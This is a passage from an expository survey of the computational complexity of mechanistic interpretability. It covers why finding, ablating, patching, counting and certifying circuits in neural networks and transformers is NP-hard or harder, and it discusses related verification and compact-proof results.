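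Measuring neurons one at a time does not provide this shortcut. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are both graphs with six vertices and six edges, and for k = 3 their networks each have 14 neurons. On the input 1, every vertex and edge neuron in both networks outputs 1. Deleting any one vertex neuron lowers the final sum by 2, and deleting any one edge neuron lowers it by 1. No score based on a single neuron's activation, or on the effect of deleting it alone, can therefore distinguish the two networks. But the triangle network has a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons, while the hexagon network needs 9, because any three edges of a hexagon touch at least four vertices.

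Deleting neurons one at a time can miss the smallest circuit here too. Take the graph with the triangle a, b, c and the extra edge cd. A program that deletes the edge neuron ab first gets stuck at 9 neurons, because the circuit then needs bc, ca and cd, which together touch all four vertices.

The network in the proof has only two hidden layers, and its weights are all 0 or 1. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that keeping models shallow does not remove the hardness. But this query is tractable for networks with one hidden layer and one output neuron, where sorting the neurons by their contributions finds the smallest circuit.

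### From MLPs to transformers

Most current work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a piece of text) and passes these vectors through attention sublayers, which carry information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. In the definition used in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023), every sublayer adds its result to the existing vector through a skip connection, and layer normalization then shifts and rescales the vector.

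Membership in NP carries over easily to transformers, because running a transformer once with some of its parts deleted also takes polynomial time. Hardness is more difficult to carry over, because the proof requires translating a hard problem into transformers. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) deals with the same asymmetry in a different problem. Earlier work had shown that threshold circuits, networks of simple yes-or-no units, can simulate transformers with limited precision. This does not imply that transformers can simulate every threshold circuit, so the paper proves its hardness result directly for a transformer model.

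For circuit finding, a direct construction is possible if the MLP sublayers use ReLU neurons. The vertex neurons go in one MLP sublayer and the edge neurons in the next, and all attention weights are zero. Each vertex neuron writes its value into its own coordinate of the token's vector, and the edge neurons read it from there. The skip connections don't break the construction, since they only preserve what earlier sublayers have written.

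Layer normalization is harder to handle because it divides the vector by a number that depends on which neurons remain. The construction therefore reserves one coordinate for a constant and uses it to supply all the biases. The division then scales the biases and the activations by the same factor, so the final sum keeps its sign. Layer normalization also subtracts the average, but this has no effect if each value appears in a second coordinate with a minus sign, since the average is then always zero. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether some set of u MLP neurons in a transformer is enough to reproduce the transformer's output when the other MLP neurons are set to zero.

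Many language models use smooth functions such as SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), instead of ReLU. Huben and Morris note that a rescaled SiLU can approximate ReLU as closely as needed. Lowering the output bias by one half lets the reduction tolerate small errors, because the sums it must distinguish are then at least one half above or below zero.

A single attention head can provably compute the same function as one SiLU neuron. The head lets each token attend only to itself and to one fixed extra token. If the neuron's input is z, the head gives the token itself a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and multiplies this by z, which is exactly SiLU. This suggests that choosing among attention heads is hard too, but doesn't prove it, because the construction needs one head per neuron and an unusual restriction on what each token can attend to. Nobody has shown that ordinary heads give equally hard problems.

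### What counts as a part of a transformer

The result about neurons does not automatically apply to searches on language models, because many of those searches use components larger than single neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) lets the user decide whether a node is a neuron, an attention head or something else. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that several well-known methods treat each attention head and each MLP block as one node to save computation.

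In the transformer just described, one MLP block contains all the vertex neurons and another contains all the edge neurons. A search over whole blocks would finish at once, because there are only two MLP blocks to consider and both are necessary. The search becomes hard again if every neuron gets its own block, but a graph with 100 vertices could then require about 5,000 blocks, far more than language models have. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that treating whole blocks as units simplifies the search, but they analyze single neurons because they think neurons better reflect the meaning of a network's computations.

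Practical methods also change the question in other ways:

- *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* looks for the smallest subgraph whose loss on a task exceeds the full model's by at most a tolerance ε. This makes no difference to the reduction when the task is a single input and the output is 0 or 1, unless ε is large enough to allow the wrong answer.
- In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), removing a connection means replacing the value it carries with one from a corrupted input. The reduction sets deleted neurons to zero, so queries with replaced values need proofs of their own.
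- *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a "soft circuit", which assigns a real number to each connection instead of keeping or deleting it. A proof about choosing subsets does not apply directly to this kind of circuit.

### Constructed and trained networks

The reduction constructs each network's weights from a graph rather than by training. This is valid because the query accepts any MLP as input. The theorem would hold even if every trained network had a small circuit that was easy to find. To prove hardness for trained networks, one would have to show that some training procedure, on some data, produces networks that encode hard graph problems.

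The weights in the hard instances need not be exactly 0 and 1. If we lower the output bias by one half, sufficiently small changes to all the weights leave every circuit's output the same. Each hard network therefore has a small region of equally hard networks around it. This region shrinks as the graph grows, and the proof gives no reason to expect training to produce a network inside it.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about interpretability problems to justify further assumptions. They also say experiments suggest that the worst case is a lower bound on real-world difficulty, citing work in which existing heuristics disagreed or found circuits that did not reproduce the network's behavior. These experiments are weak evidence for that claim, because a poor heuristic can also fail on an easy instance.

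## Ablation, patching, necessity and counting

A sufficient circuit produces the network's output on its own. Researchers also delete neurons to break a behavior, overwrite activations to force one, and ask how many circuits could account for a behavior. Adolfi and colleagues defined queries for all these aims. Most of the queries are at least as hard as finding a small sufficient circuit, but one is easy.

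### Deleting neurons from the full network

In an ablation experiment, a researcher deletes some neurons, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output has changed. The corresponding query takes a network M, an input x and a budget u, and asks for a set S of at most u neurons such that

[M∖S](x) ≠ M(x),

where M∖S is the network without S. An answer identifies neurons that the network depends on in its current state, and gives the researcher a way to switch the behavior off.

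This may look like the sufficient-circuit query in reverse. If one neuron is enough to produce the output, deleting it should destroy the output. A network with two redundant neurons shows that this is wrong. It has one input neuron, three hidden neurons D, E and F that copy the input, and an output neuron that gives 1 when its sum is above zero. D and E connect to the output with weight 1 and F with weight 0. (F does nothing, but ablation must leave some path from input to output.)

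On input 1 the final sum is 2 and the network outputs 1. Either D or E alone gives a sum of 1, which is enough to produce the same output. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the output, because the other is still there, so neither is necessary. The smallest set whose deletion changes the output contains both D and E. A researcher who found the circuit with D alone would have a minimum-size sufficient circuit, but might wrongly predict that deleting D stops the behavior.

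The opposite mismatch can also occur, where deleting a component changes the output even though a circuit without it is sufficient. If F's weight is −1 instead, the full sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the output is still 1. Deleting D lowers the sum to 0 and changes the output, although E alone is still sufficient. The results differ because ablating D leaves F active, whereas the circuit with E alone leaves F out.

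The ablation query is NP-complete. It is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed set of neurons to delete. The hardness proof again reduces from Clique, but here deleting neurons has to switch vertices on. Each vertex gets an exciting neuron, an inhibiting neuron and a relay. The exciting neuron feeds the relay with weight 1 and the inhibiting neuron feeds it with weight −2, so the relay outputs max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Deleting the inhibiting neuron raises this output to 1. The relays feed the same edge neurons and output neuron as in the proof for sufficient circuits.

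The output therefore changes from 0 to 1 only if the switched-on vertices have at least k(k−1)/2 edges among them. With k deletions, this requires a clique of size k. Deleting any other kind of neuron can't raise the final sum. For k = 3, deleting the inhibiting neurons of a triangle makes the final sum 3 − 2 = 1, which changes the output. In a four-cycle, three deletions activate at most two edge neurons, so the final sum is at most 2 − 2 = 0 and the output stays 0.

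### Clamping and patching

Clamping fixes neurons at a chosen value r instead of deleting them. The task is to find at most u neurons that change the output when all are clamped to r. Output neurons are excluded because clamping them would make the problem trivial. A solution gives researchers a direct way to change the network's behavior.

This query is also NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof makes each vertex an input neuron and each edge a hidden neuron, and starts with all of them at zero. Clamping the k input neurons of a clique at 1 activates k(k−1)/2 edge neurons, which is enough to change the output. One could also clamp edge neurons directly, but each such clamp activates only one of them. This is too few if k is at least 4. (For k = 3, three clamped edge neurons would be enough, so the proof needs k ≥ 4. This loses nothing, because triangles are easy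 to find.)

Critics of ablation point out that zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron is never at zero when the network runs normally, deleting it could give a misleading picture of its role. Patching avoids this by using activations that the network produces on another input. Given an input y, a set X of other inputs and a budget k, the patching query is to find at most k hidden neurons such that holding them at their activations from y makes the network give its output for y on every x in X. Unpatched neurons further along recompute their values as usual.

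Suppose y is a picture of a cat and X contains pictures of dogs. An answer would be a small set of neurons that make the network classify every picture in X as a cat. Such neurons drive the behavior in that context, and a researcher could use them to steer or edit the model.

Patching is NP-complete too. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by reduction from Dominating Set, the problem of choosing at most k vertices in a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbor. Their network has a hidden copy of each input and one "check" neuron per vertex. A vertex's check neuron is active when the copies for that vertex and all its neighbors are 1. The network outputs 1 if no check neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 on the all-ones input x and 1 on the all-zeros input y.

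Patching a vertex's copy sets it to 0, which turns off the check neurons of that vertex and its neighbors. So k patches produce the output for y exactly when the patched vertices form a dominating set. In the path a–b–c, patching the copy of b is enough, but patching only the copy of a leaves the check neuron of c active. Patching a check neuron turns off only that neuron, so it is never better than patching the copy of the same vertex.

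So the problem remains hard even with realistic activations. A weaker patching query has a fast algorithm, but it guarantees only that one known neuron in the set matters.

### Sets that every sufficient circuit needs

An ablation result holds for the full network but may fail once other neurons are deleted. In the version of the redundant network where F has weight −1, deleting D breaks the behavior, but deleting F as well restores it. A necessary circuit is a set S of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Deleting S therefore leaves no sufficient circuit intact, so the behavior stays broken whatever else one deletes. With such a set, a researcher could reliably disable a behavior in a network with many backup circuits.

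In one of their tables, Adolfi and colleagues describe necessary circuits as the neurons that are part of all circuits for a behavior. Their formal definition is weaker and requires only that a necessary circuit share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. In the redundant network, {D, E} is a necessary circuit because every sufficient circuit contains D or E, although neither neuron is in all of them. A necessary circuit should also contain only hidden neurons, as it does in their proof, because otherwise the output neuron alone would always qualify.

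Checking a necessary circuit is harder than checking an ablation. One run without S is no longer enough, because some smaller circuit outside S might still be sufficient. The query has the pattern of Σ₂ᵖ:

there is a set S of at most k neurons such that, for all sufficient circuits C, S and C overlap.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit is NP-hard. They use Hitting Set, the problem of choosing at most k elements so that each of several given groups contains a chosen one. Their network has one neuron for each element and one for each group. A group neuron is active only if all its elements are present, and one active group neuron is enough for output 1. Every sufficient circuit therefore contains all the element neurons of at least one group, and a set of element neurons overlaps every sufficient circuit exactly when it includes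 an element from every group.

Like the one-hidden-layer proof for input features, this proof uses networks with no negative weights, where a single run checks a proposed set. It therefore doesn't establish whether the query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Robustness to deletion

A network is k-robust on an input x, relative to a region H of its neurons, if deleting any k or fewer neurons from H leaves the output unchanged. The redundant network is 1-robust relative to its hidden neurons but not 2-robust. A researcher who finds that a network is k-robust therefore knows that the behavior has backups.

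If H is the whole network, this query is the ablation query with "yes" and "no" swapped, because the network is k-robust exactly when no set of at most k neurons breaks the behavior. A breaking set is therefore short evidence for a "no" answer, and the query is coNP-complete. Refuting robustness to five deletions takes one run with the right five neurons deleted, while confirming it by brute force in a region of 100 neurons takes about 79 million runs. That is feasible for a small network, and the method also works on larger networks if the region is small.

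### Neurons tested one at a time

The easy query concerns neurons that respond to one kind of input and not to another. Neuroscientists sometimes call them grandmother neurons, AI researchers call them concept neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues call them gnostic neurons. Given two finite sets of inputs, X and Y, a threshold t and a number k, the query asks for at least k neurons whose activation is at least t on every input in X and below t on every input in Y. If X contains pictures of dogs and Y pictures without dogs, these neurons are candidates for editing to change how the network handles dogs.

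An algorithm can run the network once on each input, record the activations and test every neuron separately. With 1,000 inputs in each set and a million neurons, this takes 2,000 runs and at most two billion comparisons. Whether one neuron passes doesn't depend on which others pass, so the algorithm keeps every neuron that passes. The query remains in P even if it also requires that silencing each neuron by itself changes some behavior.

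Ablation is just as easy when u = 1. A network of 10,000 neurons needs at most 10,000 runs, one for each neuron deleted. But deleting neurons one at a time would reveal nothing in the redundant network, where only deleting D and E together has an effect. Testing every set of three among 10,000 neurons would take about 167 billion runs.

As with sufficient circuits, results for single neurons may not even help narrow the search. These queries are computationally hard because they require choosing neurons that have an effect in combination. The concept-neuron query would also become NP-hard if it asked for a small group of responsive neurons whose *joint* deletion changes the output, because with t = 0 and Y empty, every hidden neuron counts as responsive and the query is essentially ablation.

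### Counting sufficient circuits

The counting query returns the number of sufficient circuits with at most u neurons. For a given input, computing this number is #P-complete. Hardness follows from the reduction from Clique to sufficient circuits, in which each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit with at most u neurons. The number of circuits therefore equals the number of cliques, which is #P-hard to compute. Estimating the number is also hard in general, because even an estimate correct to within a factor of a million would reveal whether any such circuit exists, and deciding that is the original NP-complete problem.

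Adolfi and colleagues studied counting because the number of solutions affects how likely a heuristic search is to find one. Redundancy increases that number, which may make a solution easier to find but also leaves the researcher with competing explanations.

In an extreme case, the graph has 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, and k = 10. The same construction then gives a network of 212 neurons. Any 10 vertex neurons, together with the 45 edge neurons between them and the input and output neurons, form a minimum-size sufficient circuit. Finding one is trivial, but there are 184,756 of them. All of them satisfy the sufficient-circuit query equally well, and each vertex neuron appears in exactly half of them.

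*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity the Rashomon effect and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because different analyses can yield different circuits for the same language model behavior. Ideally, a researcher who reports one circuit would also report how many others fit equally well, but in the worst case counting them is harder than finding one.

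### Settled and open cases

The table gives Adolfi and colleagues' results for known inputs and for every possible input. The last column covers approximating the best possible size on known inputs. A question mark means they leave the case open, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

| Query | What an answer offers | Known inputs | Every input | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | A short description; a part that works alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Hard |
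| Ablation | A way to break the behavior in the full network | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Hard |
| Clamping | A way to change the behavior by fixing activations | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Hard |
| Patching | Neurons that drive the behavior; steering and editing | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Hard |
| Necessary circuit | Key subcomputations; a way to break every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Hard |
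| Robustness | A measure of redundancy; a guarantee against damage | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | ? |
| Counting | The number of competing explanations | #P-complete | #P-hard | – |
| Concept neurons | Places to edit a concept | In P | ? | – |

The paper's appendix partly fills the open cell for robustness with a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed distance of the largest k for which a network is k-robust. That k is one less than the size of the smallest breaking set, so the same limit applies to approximating that size.

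The entry for robustness on every input can be narrowed to coNP-complete. Π₂ᵖ allows "for all" followed by "there is", but this query has only "for all". A breaking set and one input on which it changes the output are short evidence for a "no" answer, so the query is in coNP, and it is also coNP-hard.

A natural way to extend the concept neuron problem to every input would be to let Y contain all inputs outside X. Testing even a single neuron would then be coNP-hard, because the neuron might compute any logical formula, and testing it would require showing that no input outside X makes the formula true.

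## Checking whether a circuit or explanation is faithful

A circuit is faithful if it agrees with the network, and how hard this is to check depends on which inputs the claim covers. Suppose a network computes f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), and a circuit lacks the neuron for x₂ AND x₃, so it outputs x₁. The two agree on (1,1,1) and (0,0,0). Among all eight inputs, they disagree only on (0,1,1), so the disagreement rate is 1/8. The circuit is therefore faithful on the two listed inputs and on most inputs, but not on all of them.

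Checking a circuit on a list of known inputs takes just one run of the network and one run of the circuit per input, but the result covers only those inputs.

### Estimating the disagreement rate

To learn about a wider population of inputs, a researcher can draw inputs at random and count the disagreements. If p is the true disagreement rate and p̂ is the rate among n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

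P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, this requires n = ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each run of a larger network takes more computation.

Such an estimate can still miss rare failures. Even if the circuit agrees with the network on all 26,500 samples, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 1 in 5,750 at the same level of confidence. With a million inputs a day, that would be more than 170 daily failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million samples without a disagreement.

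The bound also assumes that the circuit was chosen without using the samples. A search program that tries many circuits on the same samples may pick one that fits them by luck. Fresh samples avoid this problem, and so does a larger sample, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of circuits. A network with 100 removable neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ circuits, yet about 373,000 samples are enough to estimate all their disagreement rates at once with the same error and confidence, so the difficulty of finding circuits doesn't come from a lack of data.

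### Why checking every input is hard

A single disagreement refutes a claim that a circuit or explanation is faithful on every input, so checking such a claim is in coNP when inputs are binary. A short reduction shows that it is also coNP-hard.

Given a logical formula, we can build a network that computes it, using ReLU neurons as gates. The last hidden neuron, g, outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. It connects to the output neuron with weight 1, and the output neuron has a bias of −1/2, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The proposed circuit contains every neuron except g, so its final sum is always −1/2 and it outputs 0 on every input.

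The circuit is faithful on every input exactly when the formula is never true, that is, when it is unsatisfiable. For example, (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁) AND (NOT x₂) is unsatisfiable, so the circuit for this formula is faithful. If we replace NOT x₂ with x₂, the input (0,1) makes the formula true, and there the network outputs 1 while the circuit outputs 0. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so checking the circuit is coNP-complete too. (If a circuit must keep some path from input to output, we can add a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0.)

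The check is hard even though the circuit is already given and lacks only one neuron. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help much. If the network returned the value of g instead of a yes or no, the circuit's error would be either 0 or 1, so the check would be hard for any tolerance below 1.

Random sampling does not avoid the difficulty shown by the proof. If exactly one setting of 100 variables makes the formula true, the disagreement rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Sampling would almost certainly miss that input, even though its estimate of a rate close to zero would be correct.

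Inputs between 0 and 1 need an extra step. The formula (x OR x) AND (NOT x OR NOT x) is unsatisfiable, but at x = 0.5 each bracket computes min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the network outputs 1. To prevent this, we can subtract a penalty from the sum inside g. Each variable x adds min(x, 1 − x) times the number of conditions in the formula to the penalty. The penalty is zero when all inputs are 0 or 1. In the example, it is 4 × 0.5 = 2 at x = 0.5, which turns g off. For any formula made of OR-groups joined by AND, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 changes the sum by no more than the penalty, so an unsatisfiable formula never activates g.

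### Neural network verification

Researchers in neural network verification had already studied the more general problem of whether any permitted input to a network leads to an unsafe output, where linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver for this problem on ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete.

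The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. The evidence for a "yes" answer must be short, and they proposed using the unsafe input itself. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the input's coordinates are real numbers, and that the proof didn't limit how many digits they need. The hardness half of the proof had a similar problem with fractional inputs.

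Sälzer and Lange's repair uses a list of which ReLU neurons are active as different evidence. Once the list is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function of the input, so finding an unsafe input becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A network with ten ReLU neurons has at most 1,024 such lists, so verification is easy if the number of ReLU neurons stays small. Few other restrictions help, and in the expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard if the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

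Checking a circuit means comparing two networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) states that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other on a given set of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that the proof that this problem is in coNP has the same gap as the membership proof by Katz and colleagues. It also proves that finding an input on which two networks rank different classes first is NP-complete. These theorems are about arbitrary pairs of networks, whereas a circuit is part of the network it is compared with. A special case can be easier than the general problem, but the reduction with the missing neuron g shows that this one is still hard.

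### Transformers and texts of any length

An MLP has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read texts of different lengths, and this can make checking much harder. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text at all. (An encoder reads a whole text and, in their setting, returns a single number; it accepts the text if that number is 1.)

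| Restriction on the encoder or text | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Text has at most n symbols, n written as n tally marks | NP-complete |
| Text has at most n symbols, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Every number has a fixed number of bits | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm, however slow, answers correctly for every encoder in the class. Sälzer and colleagues proved this for encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and compute the scores with a small ReLU network. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long. The notation for n matters because a limit of a million symbols takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the accepted text could be a million symbols long. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time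 algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

These results apply to circuits through the same construction as before. If we add a last neuron that is active only when the encoder accepts, the circuit without that neuron is faithful on every text exactly when the encoder accepts no text. The results also apply to sufficient reasons. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter and a set of suspicious words that supposedly always leads to rejection. Checking the set means looking for a text that contains all the words and is still accepted. If the set is empty, this is the original question of whether the encoder accepts any text.

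Deployed language models handle texts of limited length at fixed precision, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

### Certifying circuits in image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues chose a domain between a list of inputs and all possible inputs. They required a circuit to agree with the network on a few images and on every image close to them, meaning that no input value differs by more than ε. Each neighborhood contains infinitely many inputs, so no list can cover it.

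Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The combined network returns both sets of outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that they never differ by more than a tolerance δ. For classifiers, the comparison uses the score for the correct class.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the outputs. If these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU neuron being active or inactive, and calculates tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so Hadad and colleagues limited this stage to 45 seconds per query.

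The experiments compared two versions of a simple search that goes through the network from the last layer to the first, deleting each part it can without failing a check. One version checks only three images. The other uses the verifier to check the neighborhoods of those images. The parts are neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST). In the networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet), they are filters, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. The table gives average sizes and times. "Robust" means that the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the neighborhoods.

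| Dataset | Parts in network | Size, three images checked | Share robust | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All certified circuits were robust. On average, they had 0.7 to 3.3 more parts than the circuits checked on three images, and took from minutes to most of an hour to find, instead of less than a second.

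The 100% figure follows from the method, since the search keeps a deletion only if the verifier certifies the result. The low figures for the other circuits show that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement in the neighborhoods around those images. Hadad and colleagues did not test a search that samples thousands of images from each neighborhood, so these results don't show that sampling in general works badly. Their claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits is too strong. ReLU networks are continuous, so a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance on an image remains within it in some small neighborhood of that image. In their tests, 73.7% of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits were robust at a radius of 0.007, compared with 46.5% at the radius of 0.015 used in the table.

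The radius also affects how informative a certified circuit is. For MNIST, the average certified circuit has 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 28.8 at 0.05. The larger circuit has a stronger guarantee but explains little, because it contains nearly the whole network.

The results also depend on how agreement is measured. Hadad and colleagues tried a looser criterion for MNIST, which required only that the winning class keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. By that criterion, 73% of the circuits checked on three images were robust, and they had 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones.

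### Certifying patched circuits

These circuits had their missing parts set to zero. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits whose missing parts take activations from another input. The circuit's own input image stays fixed, and the verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every nearby image that could supply the activations. Hadad and colleagues compared the certified circuits with circuits found by setting missing parts to zero or to their average activation.

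| Dataset | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with averages | Size, zeros / averages / certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 s |

The robustness figures exclude cases in which the verifier timed out while checking the comparison circuits. These were 31% of cases for CIFAR-10 and 12% for MNIST, so the true shares could be quite different, especially for CIFAR-10. In the experiment with varied inputs, at most 5% of cases timed out.

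For MNIST, the certified circuits are even smaller than the others. This makes sense because activations from a nearby image are close to the original ones, so a part left out of the circuit still contributes almost what it did before. If the radius were zero, every omitted part would keep its original activation and even an empty circuit would pass. The measured sizes fit this explanation, rising from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. A small circuit certified this way may therefore depend heavily on the parts it leaves out. Hadad and colleagues also combined the two guarantees, varying the image and the patched activations together, to study how small certified circuits can be.

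The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and the MNIST network has only 10,479 parameters. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a discovery method returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This stability doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful, since a method could return the same wrong circuit every time.

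### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier typically uses only a network's architecture and weights, not an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could shorten a proof of the network's performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

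The task has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one can calculate a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues looked for programs that use less computation to calculate a lower bound on accuracy. They proved that each program's bound is valid for any model with this architecture, though it may be uselessly low if the explanation behind the program is wrong for that model.

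In this explanation, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. A program can use this to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last, and one other. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the model is right on the input 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right on every simpler sequence that ends in 12, has 40 as its largest number, and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 9. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of largest, last, and other number. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order.

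| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of about 16 lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so these drops come entirely from the proofs.

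Shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use worst-case bounds for whatever they don't calculate exactly. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 5 and 1 on one input, and 1 and 5 on another. Their sum is 6 on both inputs, but a proof that bounds each part separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 1 + 1 = 2. Knowing how each part varies with the input helps avoid such losses, and this is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

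The losses can also multiply from one step to the next. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern describes it almost completely. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that when errors in real networks don't build up, there is often no short explanation for why. If so, researchers may be unable to find short proofs even for networks they understand well. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases.

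For a fixed type of proof, models that fit the explanation more closely tended to get better bounds. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. This suggests using the proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this use, in which an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

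A poor bound is harder to interpret, because either the explanation or the proof technique could be at fault. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two permutations into one. Its explanation gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out to work differently from how the explanation described.

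## One input or every input: local and global explanations

A claim about every input is harder to check than a claim about one, and for circuits, the corresponding search is harder too. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every input. For input features, however, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) showed in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that in neural networks, a small set that works for every input is easier to find than one that works for a single input.

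A set S of features is a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason at every input. In other words, any two inputs that agree on S get the same output. Let (x_S; z) be the input that takes the features in S from x and all others from z. The four queries for MLPs are then as follows, where C and S must stay within a budget:

| Query | Condition | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, one input x | There is C such that C(x) = M(x) | NP-complete |
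| Circuit, every input | There is C such that, for all x, C(x) = M(x) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Features, one input x | There is S such that, for all z, M(x_S; z) = M(x) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Features, every input | There is S such that, for all x and z, M(x_S; z) = M(x) | coNP-complete |

Requiring a circuit to work on every input instead of one adds a "for all" to the query. The feature query already has a "for all" for a single input, because the free features can take any values. Covering every input x only extends that "for all", so the pattern of quantifiers stays the same. The feature query's complexity still drops to coNP, because only one set S is worth considering and the "there is" becomes unnecessary.

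### Why circuits for every input are Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find

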